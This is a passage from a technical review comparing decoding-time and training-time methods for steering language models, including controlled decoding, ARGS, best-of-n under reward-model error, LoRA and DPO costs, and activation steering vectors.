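Mudgal and colleagues also used the scorer to choose between blocks of text. The base model writes K possible continuations of, say, 32 tokens each. The program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward and repeats the process from there. This is ordinary sampling when K is 1, and best-of-n when a block is as long as a whole response.

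"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" compares methods by the reward gained at a given KL divergence from the base model. The divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 2.9 for n = 50, so best-of-n stays close to the base model. In the first test, where the reward was response length, blockwise CD-Q with 6 continuations per block did about as well as best-of-50, and both did better than tuning with PPO or DPO.

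Length is easy to predict and involves no human judgement. When the goal was a helpful and harmless response, as judged by a larger model, blockwise decoding beat PPO but didn't match best-of-n, and token-by-token steering offered little improvement over the other methods. A likely reason is that the scorers were less accurate than the reward model used to train them. They picked the response people preferred from a pair of finished responses about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. Best-of-n avoids this loss of accuracy because it applies the reward model directly to finished text.

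The scorer still had practical advantages. It worked on a different base model without retraining, and users could combine scorers for helpfulness and length in any proportion during generation. Tuned models would need new training for each combination.

Mudgal and colleagues divided alignment methods into "generator improvement", which changes the model's weights, and "inference-time add-on" solutions, and placed FUDGE beside best-of-n in the second category. Their paper took FUDGE from controllable generation research and gave it a new theoretical basis, but kept it in the same category under a different category name.

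### ARGS and the reward of half a sentence

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, used a simpler design that omits the value function. At each step, the program takes the base model's most probable tokens (usually ten), adds each one to the text so far, and runs a reward model on the result. It then picks the token with the highest

language model's score + w × reward of the text so far with the token added

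This is weighted decoding with a reward model in place of a word list. The reward model was trained on pairs of finished responses, so its training did not teach it to judge unfinished ones. When Khanov and colleagues increased the weight w, the average reward rose at first and then fell. They suspected that a high weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the whole response, as one would expect when the score covers only the text generated so far.

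With a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Llama, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy search. This percentage means little, because adding a constant to every reward would change it without changing how the responses rank. GPT-4 judged the ARGS responses at least as good as those from greedy search in 64.33% of comparisons, and at least as good as those from nucleus sampling in 55.33%. Both figures include ties, so ARGS may not have won more often than it lost against nucleus sampling.

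They also compared it with training, on a smaller model and a dataset of Reddit preferences.

| Method | Category in *ARGS* | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | decoding-based | 5.98 |
| PPO | training-based | 5.88 |
| DPO | training-based | 5.65 |

The reward model that scored all three methods also guided the ARGS search and provided the training signal for PPO, which puts DPO at a disadvantage. The table shows that search can score as well as PPO on a given reward model, but not that people would like the responses equally well. In one test with a larger model, ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy search.

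Khanov and colleagues presented decoding-time alignment as a new perspective. They cited PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts but said this work hadn't connected decoding to alignment, particularly through a reward model. That was a fair description of the earlier papers' framing, although the formula was seven years old. Their method, ARGS, has since become a standard point of comparison. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) tests its method against ARGS, best-of-n and a form of rejection sampling that targets the RLHF optimum.

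More recent work has studied which parts of a response to search most. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) divides responses into blocks and draws more candidates for the early blocks than the later ones, for example 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 for each. It was tested against best-of-30 with the same total compute, on eight models and four sets of prompts covering harmful requests, film reviews and school mathematics. It had a higher win rate against the unsteered model than best-of-30 did in 31 of the 32 comparisons. The largest difference was on mathematics with Mistral-7B, where its win rate was 77.2% and best-of-30's was 53.7%.

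Searching early makes sense because the first block limits everything after it. But early search relies on scoring beginnings accurately, and the mathematics tests used a reward model trained to find mistakes in intermediate steps. The advantage could easily disappear with a scorer as unreliable as those of Mudgal and colleagues were on helpfulness.

### The score as a proxy

Reaching π* exactly is useful only if the score measures the right thing. Korbak and colleagues treat a badly chosen target and a failure to reach it as separate problems. Better training or decoding can fix only the second.

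By 2021, researchers working on toxicity had found the first fault. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) tested both training and decoding methods, including filtered training data and PPLM. The methods readily improved the automatic toxicity score but made the models worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier when it still classified a text as toxic. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) found similar damage from DAPT, PPLM and GeDi, and traced it to toxicity datasets in which harmless mentions of minority identities, or features of African-American English, were associated with toxic labels.

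The formula for π* shows how this happens and why stronger steering makes it worse. Suppose a classifier gives ordinary harmless text a 0.99 chance of being non-toxic but gives equally harmless text in a minority dialect only 0.6. With β = 1, the target lowers the dialect's probability relative to other harmless text by about 40%. An exponent of 30 lowers it by a factor of over three million. A perfectly trained model and a perfect decoding method would both reproduce this error.

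Reward models cover far more than toxicity, but they too learn from people who often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. The KL penalty limits how far a model can exploit the reward model's errors, but it can't distinguish real improvements from apparent ones. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports a finding that, at the same distance from the base model, training with an explicit penalty scored higher on the reward model than training without one, but gained no more true reward.

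### Why more samples can make best-of-n worse

Best-of-n has no explicit penalty for moving away from the base model, so n controls how strongly it steers. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analysed best-of-n with an imperfect reward model. They defined the model's error ε as the root-mean-square difference between estimated and true reward, over responses from the base model.

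An average of this kind can hide large errors on rare responses. Suppose that 10% of the base model's responses are good and have an estimated reward of 0.9. Another 0.1% are worthless, but the reward model mistakenly scores them 1. The rest score 0. The mistake adds only 0.001 to the mean squared error, but best-of-n returns a worthless response whenever the samples include one. With 30 samples, the chance of including a good response is 96%, and the chance of including a worthless one is 3%. With 5,000 samples, best-of-n returns a worthless response more than 99% of the time.

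The KL-penalised target is less affected by the same mistake, as long as the steering isn't too strong. With β = 0.1, π* gives the worthless response a probability of under 3%, and soft best-of-n would level off at that value as it drew more samples. With the stronger steering of β = 0.02, the probability rises to about 60%.

Huang and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment on school mathematics. As n grew, the reward model's score for the chosen answers kept rising, while the share of correct answers rose and then fell. They also proved that in some cases best-of-n must get worse as n grows past some point, and that even with an ideal n it achieves the best possible result only under strict assumptions about the base model's coverage.

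They also found a limit for every method that works by sampling and scoring responses. In the worst case, its true reward falls short of an ideal policy's by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

where C measures how much more probable the ideal policy makes its responses than the base model does. If the ideal policy always gives a response that the base model writes once in a hundred attempts, C is 100. An ε of 0.1 then means a possible shortfall of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. More computation can't remove it, because the samples contain no information about where the reward model is wrong. The developer needs either a better reward model or a base model that writes good responses more often.

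Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches this limit up to a constant factor by replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which penalises rare responses much more heavily. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared probability ratio minus 1. Making a one-in-a-thousand response certain gives a KL divergence of 6.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 999. In the mathematics experiment, the algorithm's accuracy didn't fall as the number of samples grew, although the user still has to choose the strength of the penalty. The same idea already existed in a training-time method called χPO, and they adapted it to inference using rejection sampling.

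## Assumptions of 2019–2021 that no longer hold

The equivalence between RLHF and Bayes' rule applies to any language model, but the practical case for decoding-time methods depended on the models and computers of 2019–2021. Researchers assumed that a model couldn't follow instructions and cost too much to retrain. They also assumed that they could see its token probabilities, that the goal was to control one attribute of a short text, and that decoding was a separate step after training. These assumptions were reasonable at the time, but how much they still hold depends largely on who is steering and which model they use.

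### A model that couldn't follow instructions

Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL on control codes partly because prompts gave little control over a purely pretrained model. Instruction tuning later let users get the text they wanted by asking for it.

Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, tested whether the older methods were still worth using. Most of their experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model. The decoding methods they tested included FUDGE, DExperts and NeuroLogic A\*esque, which finishes the text greedily after each candidate token and scores the result. They compared these methods with a plain instruction, such as "Continue the prompt and make the output have a positive sentiment", given either alone or with two worked examples. They did not try to improve the instruction's wording.

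For most tasks, each method continued 50 prompts, and three crowdworkers rated every continuation from 1 to 10 for the attribute and for fluency. Ashok wrote the human texts for comparison. The table gives the attribute ratings for three of the tasks.

| Method, on Mistral 7B Instruct | Non-toxic | Positive | World news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 |
| Instruction alone | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 |
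| Instruction with two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 |

The gaps are small, but nearly all favor the plain instruction. It beat every decoding method on these tasks and on two others, sensationalism and excitement, although it led FUDGE by only 0.02 on sensationalism. The older methods still worked. FUDGE scored 7.38 for avoiding toxicity on the pretrained version of Mistral, almost the same as on the tuned version, while the unsteered pretrained model scored 6.48. Ashok and Póczos reported instructions and decoding methods as alternatives, so their results don't show whether FUDGE would improve a model that was also given an instruction.

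Instructions did much worse when the task involved counting. When instructed to write exactly five words, Mistral did so 12% of the time, and no method produced a text with exactly two verbs. NeuroLogic always produced exactly two sentences when required, compared with 92% of the time for the instruction. However, it kept to a limit of five words only 5% of the time, while the instruction succeeded 72% of the time.

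In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion parameters. They tried to make the models include 500 different concepts in their answers to ordinary requests. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one made the overall score zero.

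Prompting averaged 0.89. The best fine-tuning method, LoReFT, which learns a small edit to the model's activations, averaged 0.74, and steering with sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.17. Prompting's lead over LoReFT came entirely from the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77. On the smaller model, both scored 0.71. This suggests that prompting gains more than fine-tuning does as models improve, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

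In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that *AxBench* had underrated sparse autoencoders. With a better way of choosing and labelling features, the autoencoders came close to the benchmark's score for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lightweight form of fine-tuning. But LoRA had scored 0.62 in the original test, well below prompting. Neither paper shows how prompting compares with FUDGE or DExperts, because *AxBench* tested changes to activations, not to token probabilities.

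In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz found that specialised methods outperformed general chat models, the opposite of what Ashok and Póczos concluded. The table shows how often the text had the requested attribute. Prior CTG steers with learned prefixes, and C BART is a model fine-tuned to insert keywords.

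| Task | Best specialised method | GeDi | Llama 2 70B Chat, instruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 92.6% (Prior CTG) | 91.2% | 90.7% |
| Topic | 84.3% (Prior CTG) | 84.0% | 55.6% |
| All four keywords | 100% (C BART) | not tested | 27.6% |

This is weak evidence about current models, because Lorandi and Belz selected their methods in September 2023 and used chat models from that year. They also relied entirely on automatic scores. All three of their topic classifiers were trained on the same collection of news stories, and one came from the paper that introduced Prior CTG. A chat model might write about business in a way that people would recognise but these classifiers would miss. DExperts scored 50.4% on a choice between positive and negative, no better than chance, although its developers had reported about 95%, so its steering probably wasn't working in this setup.

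The keyword result is harder to dismiss, and it supports the best defence of the older methods. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) notes that prompting is flexible and takes few resources but can't guarantee that the output meets a constraint. In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (2024), Li, Wang and colleagues asked models to write a text containing a list of keywords. GPT-3.5 included every keyword in 98% of cases when there were three, but in only 13% when there were fifteen. GPT-4 did better, but when asked for recipes with fifteen ingredients, it included all of them only 45% of the time. Models also broke up compound words, as when one turned "courthouse" into a basketball court next to a house.

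This failure could also be fixed without weighted decoding. Li and colleagues checked which keywords were missing, asked the model for a second text containing them, and had it merge the two. With this procedure, the share of a small Llama 2 chat model's recipes that included all fifteen ingredients rose from 5% to 98%, but it took several requests instead of one. Decoding-time control therefore keeps an advantage where a word or format must appear every time, but has lost it for tone. *From Instruction to Output* (2026) similarly describes decoding-level control as able to enforce some lexical and length constraints, but with little flexibility over tone and the structure of an argument.

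### The price of retraining

In *DExperts*, Liu and colleagues argued that fine-tuning was becoming "increasingly computationally infeasible for most researchers". That was true of GPT-3. Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's state. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so it would need about 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

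LoRA reduces the memory by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. Suppose a layer has a matrix W of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in all. LoRA learns a matrix B of 4,096 × 8 and a matrix A of 8 × 4,096, and the layer then uses

W + BA

In LoRA, the matrices A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as the frozen matrix W, and only A and B need gradients and optimiser states. Full fine-tuning of a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 112 gigabytes of memory, not counting activations. With LoRA, the model's frozen weights take 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or 3.5 at 4 bits, and A and B add little to that, so a single consumer GPU can be enough.

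Decoding-time methods also have to load the base model, and someone with the resources to run a model usually has nearly enough to fine-tune it with LoRA. This undermines the cost argument for decoding-time methods, even for large models. In Lorandi and Belz's tests, Llama 2 70B Chat took up about 138 gigabytes without any steering.

Decoding-time methods also use extra computation for every response. *DIFFPO* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on two versions of Llama 3 8B, one tuned only on example dialogues and the other Meta's instruction-tuned release. It measured win rates against GPT-4 on 805 questions, adjusted for length.

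| Method | When it acts | Tuned on dialogues | Meta's Instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further steering | – | 22.1% | 36.8% |
| DPO | training | 29.8% | 47.2% |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO | training | 32.3% | 52.6% |
| Best-of-4 | inference | 35.1% | 45.1% |
| ARGS | inference | 9.1% | 31.8% |

Best-of-4 was competitive with DPO on quality, while ARGS did worse than no steering. ARGS's poor result comes from a rival's test and may reflect the settings used, but it fits the earlier concern about using a reward model on unfinished text. The compute that DPO and best-of-4 need depends on how many responses the user wants.

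Using DPO to tune an eight-billion-parameter model on 60,000 pairs of responses would cost roughly $11 in GPU rental. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and DPO also runs a frozen copy of the model, which adds about two. If each response is 500 tokens long including the prompt, the data contains 60 million tokens, and tuning takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. A GPU that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $3 an hour would finish in under four hours. Failed runs and inefficient code could easily raise the cost tenfold, but most researchers could still afford $110. Collecting the preferences may cost much more.

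Best-of-4 avoids the training run but generates three extra responses per prompt, which adds six operations per parameter for each token of the final response. This extra computation would exceed that of the DPO run after 80 million tokens, or about 310,000 responses of 256 tokens, and sooner if scoring is included. A researcher with a few thousand test prompts would use less computation with best-of-4, while a company with a popular chatbot would use less with DPO.

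The gap widens with long responses. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, best-of-4 adds 30,000 tokens to each question. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that is 30 cents a question, or $300,000 for a million questions.

Papers still recommend inference-time methods because they avoid retraining. Wang and colleagues give this reason in their 2026 survey, and add that the methods work with most models. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) makes the stronger argument that a developer has to retrain for every new attribute or combination of attributes. Ten attributes that a user can switch on or off give 1,024 combinations, too many to tune a model for each. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues had 500 concepts but fully fine-tuned models for only the first 20, and only at the smaller model size, because of limited resources. Conditional training can cover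 many combinations in one run, but only of attributes chosen beforehand.

Retraining a small or medium-sized open model for one lasting purpose is now feasible. The argument that retraining costs too much still holds when the desired attribute changes often, the model is very large, or the user needs only a few responses.

### Access to token probabilities

Liu and colleagues also said an advantage of DExperts was that it needs only the base model's output, by which they meant logits, not finished text. GPT-2's parameters were public, and even GPT-3's API returned enough log-probabilities for them to steer it.

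Companies that host the most capable models have since restricted this access. In 2025, OpenAI's interface for ordinary chat models returned log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens at each position, and Anthropic's interface for Claude returned none. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, listed log-probabilities as unsupported for the reasoning models, along with temperature, nucleus sampling and bonuses for chosen tokens. Without those bonuses, even the word-list steering of *Hafez* is ruled out. Li and colleagues had met a similar limit earlier, when they could vary top-k sampling on the Llama models but not on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

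Twenty log-probabilities might be enough for some steering, since DExperts discards unlikely tokens anyway. The bigger difficulty is that the user's program has to choose each token and send the text back to get the next set. With a 500-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, the service would receive 1,000 requests containing about a million tokens, instead of one request containing 500. A provider can reduce the repeated computation by storing earlier results, but steering also requires it to let users continue a half-written answer, and not all providers do.

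Some newer methods require less access, though "black box" can be misleading. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, steer a model without seeing its logits or gradients. They change the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model:

1. They add random noise to the embeddings several times, let the model continue the prompt each time, and score the continuations for toxicity.
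2. They estimate which direction increases toxicity by averaging (change in toxicity / size of the noise) × noise over these trials.
3. They move the embeddings a small step the other way, and stop once the score falls below 0.5. This usually takes fewer than four steps.

The method treats the network as a black box from the embeddings onwards. But users of a hosted chat service submit text and can't alter the embeddings, so in practice only the provider can use the method, unless the model has open weights.

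A user who can see only a model's finished text can still steer the output by revising it. In *DIFFPO*, Chen and colleagues trained a separate model to rewrite another model's answers and used it with GPT-4o, among others. A nine-billion-parameter rewriter based on Gemma 2 raised the win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 55.8%. With an eight-billion-parameter rewriter based on Llama 3 itself, the win rate was 36.4%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from Gemma's ability to write better answers, not from the preferences the rewriter learned.

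People who download a model's weights can still read every logit, use gradients as PPLM does, and edit activations. Wu and colleagues chose Gemma 2 for *AxBench* because their tests required this kind of access. Companies that host closed models also have it, so the assumption of such access has failed only for their customers.

### One attribute in twenty tokens

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on continuations of up to 20 tokens, about 15 English words, and checked whether each was toxic or positive. Short texts made sense when the base model was GPT-2, because its longer outputs tended to drift off topic or repeat themselves. Short texts also took less computation to generate. With 10,000 prompts and 25 continuations each, a 20-token limit means at most five million tokens per method, while 2,000-token answers would mean 500 million.

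This test is still in use. Saglam and Kalogerias followed it closely in 2026, using Perspective API to score 20-token continuations, but they ran it on newer models such as Llama 3.1 8B as well as GPT-2. They chose pretrained models without safety training because those are more likely to write toxic text. Their results are useful for work with such models but provide little evidence about assistants that write long answers. They also had to rescore every earlier method because Perspective API changes over time.

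Errors accumulate in long answers. Suppose each 20-token passage has a 1% chance of containing something harmful, independently of the others. An answer of 2,000 tokens contains 100 such passages, so the chance that at least one is harmful is 63%. By the same calculation, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages would flag something in 63% of harmless answers of this length.

Imposing several requirements at once causes a similar problem. When Lorandi and Belz asked for both a sentiment and a topic, Prior CTG got the sentiment right in 85.5% of texts and the topic in 64.9%, but both in only 53.9%. Llama 2 70B Chat got both right in 48.4%. These figures are close to what we would expect if the two attributes succeeded or failed independently. If five requirements were independent in the same way, a method that met each one 90% of the time would meet all five in only 59% of texts.

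Real requests also contain requirements that apply to only part of an answer. A user might ask for a report with a table whose second column contains only dates. A penalty on every word that isn't a date would work for that column but ruin the rest of the report. *IFHierBench* (2026) notes that the older training and decoding methods all handle "flat, single-scope constraints", which apply to the whole response. It describes their ability to handle nested constraints as an open question.

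Some models write a reasoning trace before they answer, which makes it less clear what the classifier should score. A model may need to describe a dangerous procedure in its trace before it can recognise that it should refuse to explain it. Penalising that description could remove the model's basis for refusing, but scoring only the final answer would miss a plan that appears only in the trace.

An agent, a model that acts through software tools, may cause harm through a sequence of actions. Suppose an agent reads a customer database, compresses a file and uploads it to an outside address. A classifier might give each command a 99% chance of being harmless, because each is a routine operation, and multiplying the three scores gives 97%. But together the commands may amount to theft, depending on who owns the address and what the user authorised, and the commands may not show either of these.

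Looking ahead is harder for agents as well. FUDGE could learn to do it from the base model's own samples, but an agent's next steps also depend on what a website or another program returns. An action's score would have to average over those results too, and a developer can't collect them by sampling from the language model alone.

Classifiers now cover far more than sentiment and toxicity, which is the best defence of the old setup. Ashok and Póczos give a procedure for building one from a description. The model to be steered writes responses to the intended prompts, a capable model labels them according to the description, and the developer trains a classifier on the labels. Developers can then steer towards, for example, text that a five-year-old could understand. They also avoid using a classifier trained on film reviews to judge news or conversation. Judging short passages still makes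 sense for tasks such as autocomplete, but for an agent with access to a database, even a better sentence classifier would not assess the agent's actions.

### Decoding as a separate step

Work on decoding-time methods treated the base model as finished. Liu and colleagues described their base model as "out-of-the-box" and added the expert models afterwards. This suited GPT-2 because its training never involved generating text, so it favoured no particular decoding rule.

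RLHF had already begun to undermine the assumption that training and decoding were separate. When Ziegler and colleagues tuned GPT-2 in 2019, the model had to generate text during training, and its reward depended on what it sampled. This made decoding part of the training procedure, although the model was still learning to write short texts in one go.

Reasoning models extend this much further. In a typical setup, the model writes a long chain of reasoning and an answer, a program or another model checks the answer, and reinforcement learning makes successful chains more likely. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that such training raised its R1-Zero model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%, as its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model learned to use this extra computation during training because longer reasoning earned more reward,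 whereas best-of-n adds computation after training.

The developer's choices in training therefore help determine the cost of inference. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.01. Another 5,000 tokens of reasoning increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. If the developer halves the token penalty, the threshold falls to 2.5 points, and the trained model will tend to reason for longer.

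Decoding settings can also affect whether a trained model works as intended. DeepSeek recommended a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for R1 and warned that other settings could cause endless repetition or incoherent text. Adding weighted decoding to such a model may likewise disturb reasoning that it learned without weighted decoding.

Decoding can be trained while the base model stays fixed. *Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (2026) argues that most decoding rules are hand-designed and ignore the task, and uses reinforcement learning to learn a decoding policy instead. By the parameter test, this is still a decoding-time method, since the model that writes the text doesn't change. But it no longer makes sense to describe decoding as the stage after learning has stopped.

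Some evidence suggests that decoding settings matter less for ordinary chat models than they did for GPT-2, where the decoding rule could determine whether the text was readable. Li and colleagues varied the temperature, top-k and nucleus settings of several models on a task with ten keywords. The share of keywords included changed by no more than about 4%, even though the temperature ranged from 0.05 to 1. The test did not measure quality, but it suggests that users of tuned chat models can often ignore the decoding settings. Separating training from decoding also remains useful with reasoning models for methods that act on finished responses. For example, a user can draw four answers from a reasoning model and keep the best without knowing how its developer trained it.

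### Hosted models and open weights

Three of the assumptions have failed for customers of hosted frontier models. The models follow instructions, providers hide most or all of the token probabilities, and training already covers how the models use computation at inference. All three assumptions still hold for a researcher who downloads a pretrained model without instruction tuning. Such a model predicts text much like GPT-2, only better, and the researcher can apply PPLM, FUDGE or DExperts to it as their developers intended. The assumption about short texts with a single attribute also holds while the researcher chooses such a task, but it fails for both groups when the model has to write long answers or act as an agent.

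Researchers with open weights can now fine-tune a small model for a few dollars, which removes much of the original reason for avoiding retraining. Customers of a hosted model can't retrain it unless the company offers fine-tuning as a service, and even then the company decides which methods they can use. These customers have more reason than researchers did in 2021 to want a method that leaves the parameters unchanged, but most methods from that period require probabilities that they can't see.

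## Methods that belong to both sides

Customers who can't retrain a hosted model can still steer it with a prompt, but the prompt works only because the company trained the model to follow instructions. The steering therefore happens partly in training and partly when the customer uses the model. The parameter test assigns every method to one side, even though many methods involve work on both. A developer can even move some methods from one side to the other without changing the model's output.

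### Control codes and system prompts

Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL on about 50 control codes, and the user picks one for each text. Control requires both steps. Without training on these codes, GPT-2 would treat "Reviews Rating: 5.0" as ordinary words, and CTRL's training alone doesn't determine whether the next text will be a review or a horror story. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) classed CTRL as control at "training time" and GeDi and PPLM as control at "decoding time", a few months before *DExperts* made a similar division. They classified methods by when the developer does the work, not by when the user chooses the attribute.

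A system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation with a chat model, also relies on earlier training. Li and Liang tried instructions such as "summarize the following table in one sentence" on pretrained models, and these worked with GPT-3 but failed with GPT-2 and BART. The approach was the same each time, so the difference came from what the models had learned.

In their 2024 survey, Liang and colleagues put CTRL in the training stage and prompting in the inference stage, although both guide a suitably trained model with text placed before the input. A plausible reason is that CTRL's developers trained it specifically to follow control codes, whereas people who write prompts usually start from a model that someone else has tuned.

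### Helper models and learned prefixes

DExperts leaves the base model alone but needs two other fine-tuned models. Surveys have struggled to place methods that train a helper like this. Zhang and colleagues put two very similar designs on opposite sides. They classed Auxiliary Tuning, which trains a second model and adds its logits to those of a fixed base model, as fine-tuning. They classed an energy-based model as post-processing, although it also trains a second network E alongside a fixed base model and then samples from

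p(x) ∝ base probability of x × exp(−E(x))

The main difference is that Auxiliary Tuning reweights single tokens and the energy-based model reweights whole texts.

Prefix-tuning is even harder to classify because it involves ordinary training but works like a prompt. Li and Liang put a few "virtual tokens" before the input. These tokens don't correspond to words and consist only of keys and values, the same stored vectors that PPLM alters in each layer. Training adjusts these vectors to make the right output more probable, while the model's own parameters stay fixed.

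A virtual token has a key and a value, each containing 1,024 numbers, in each of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, so it takes 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers. A prefix for describing tables in words took about 250,000 numbers, or roughly five virtual tokens. At 16 bits per number, that is half a megabyte, compared with about 700 megabytes for the model. Personal prefixes for 1,000 users would therefore take 500 megabytes, while a copy of the model for each user would take 700 gigabytes in total.

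Prefix-tuning trained about 0.1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. It did about as well at describing tables and somewhat worse at writing summaries, where it scored 35.05 against 37.25 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written summaries. It saved much less time than storage, since one pass through 22,000 training examples still took 0.2 hours, compared with 0.3 for fine-tuning.

Li and Liang called prefix-tuning a lightweight alternative to fine-tuning, while *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting, lists it among "continuous prompts". The later surveys by Zhang, Liang and their colleagues also differ on whether to group it with fine-tuning or with prompting.

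PPLM and prefix-tuning differ mainly in when they optimise their keys and values and how long they keep the result. PPLM adjusts them again for every token and discards them when the text is finished, while prefix-tuning learns them once and saves them for later texts.

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds a small trained matrix BA to a frozen matrix W. It raises a different problem for the parameter test. A developer can keep BA in a separate file, much like a prefix, or replace W with the sum W + BA. The model's output is the same either way, apart from rounding, but only the replacement changes the original weights.

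### Steering vectors in training and at inference

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes how to steer a model with ActAdd. The user runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the activations at one layer. The user then subtracts one set from the other, multiplies the difference by a number that sets the steering strength, and adds the result to the activations at that layer during generation. This requires no gradients or training, although the researchers had to search for a good layer and strength.

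A similar vector can have the opposite effect when added during training. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) studied preventative steering, a method that Chen et al. (2025) published along with "persona vectors". A persona vector for evil is the average of a model's activations over many evil responses minus the average over responses that are not evil. Adding this vector at inference makes the model more evil. In preventative steering, the developer adds it while fine-tuning the model on data that might contain evil responses, and removes it afterwards. The finished model is less evil than one fine-tuned without the vector.

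Grant and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. They compared it with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to be evil to the training examples and leaves it out after training. A language model scored how evil the answers were from 0 to 100. In a separate test, the evil training answers were all in capital letters, and a good defence would still let the model learn to write in capitals.

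| Result after fine-tuning | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score, moderately evil data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Evil score, intensely evil data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Text in capitals, evil data in capitals | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

Both defences worked, but at these strengths they also blocked about half of the harmless habit of using capitals. Stronger settings prevented nearly all of the evil but blocked the capitals too. Preventative steering worked much better than inoculation prompting on a model that was already evil. After further training on intensely evil data, the model's evil score was 61 points lower with preventative steering than without it, while inoculation prompting changed the score by only 0.7 points.

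Without a defence, fine-tuning on evil answers pushes the model's activations further along the evil direction. When the vector has already moved them that way, training pushes them back, and this correction stays in the weights after the developer removes the vector. This likely explains why the defence works, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Grant and colleagues found that removing this part of the training signal only weakened the defence.

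*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes concept ablation fine-tuning, another method that edits activations in training. Throughout fine-tuning, it removes the directions associated with an unwanted concept from the activations, so that the model learns the task without using them. "Activation steering" can therefore refer to a method applied in training or at inference. ActAdd and preventative steering both add a vector to the activations, but only ActAdd does so at inference time.

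The parameter test can also depend on where a developer stores the vector. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, where b is a fixed vector of parameters called a bias. Adding εv to the result for every token gives

Wx + b + εv = Wx + (b + εv)

The developer can add εv each time the model runs, or replace the bias b with b + εv in the saved model. Both produce the same text, but under the parameter test the first is an inference-time method and the second is a training-time method.

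Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, developed a more general way to put a steering vector into the weights. In simplified form, they replace a weight matrix W with

W + α s mᵀ

where s is the steering vector scaled to length 1, α is the steering strength, and m is a vector computed from W and the average input to that part of the model. For an input x, the edit adds α(m·x)s to the output. They choose m so that m·x is positive for the average input, which means that a positive α usually pushes the model towards the trait and a negative one away from it. Finding s and m requires running the model on examples but no fine-tuning.

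Llama 3.1 8B had an evil score of 0 before steering. Ordinary steering at inference raised the score to 14.06, and the training-free weight edit by Perin and colleagues raised it to 63.26. An edit derived from a fine-tuned model reached 95.62, but it lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 77.10% to 59.97%, while the training-free edit lowered it only to 76.42%. Perin and colleagues used the strongest setting of each method that kept the text reasonably coherent. Their edit involves no training, but the parameter test classes it as a training-time method because it changes the model's weights.

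### Distilling a prompt or a search

Context distillation moves a prompt into the weights. The developer runs a model with the prompt, then fine-tunes it to respond in the same way without the prompt. If p₀ is the original model, p is the tuned one and x is a user's request, training minimises the average over requests of

KL(p₀(response | prompt, x), p(response | x))

In 2021, Anthropic researchers described context distillation, which trains a model to respond without a prompt as it would with one. Their prompt was a long series of sample conversations with a helpful assistant. After distillation, the model no longer has to read the prompt before each request, and users can't remove it. But changing a distilled prompt requires another round of training, whereas a developer can edit an ordinary system prompt in seconds.

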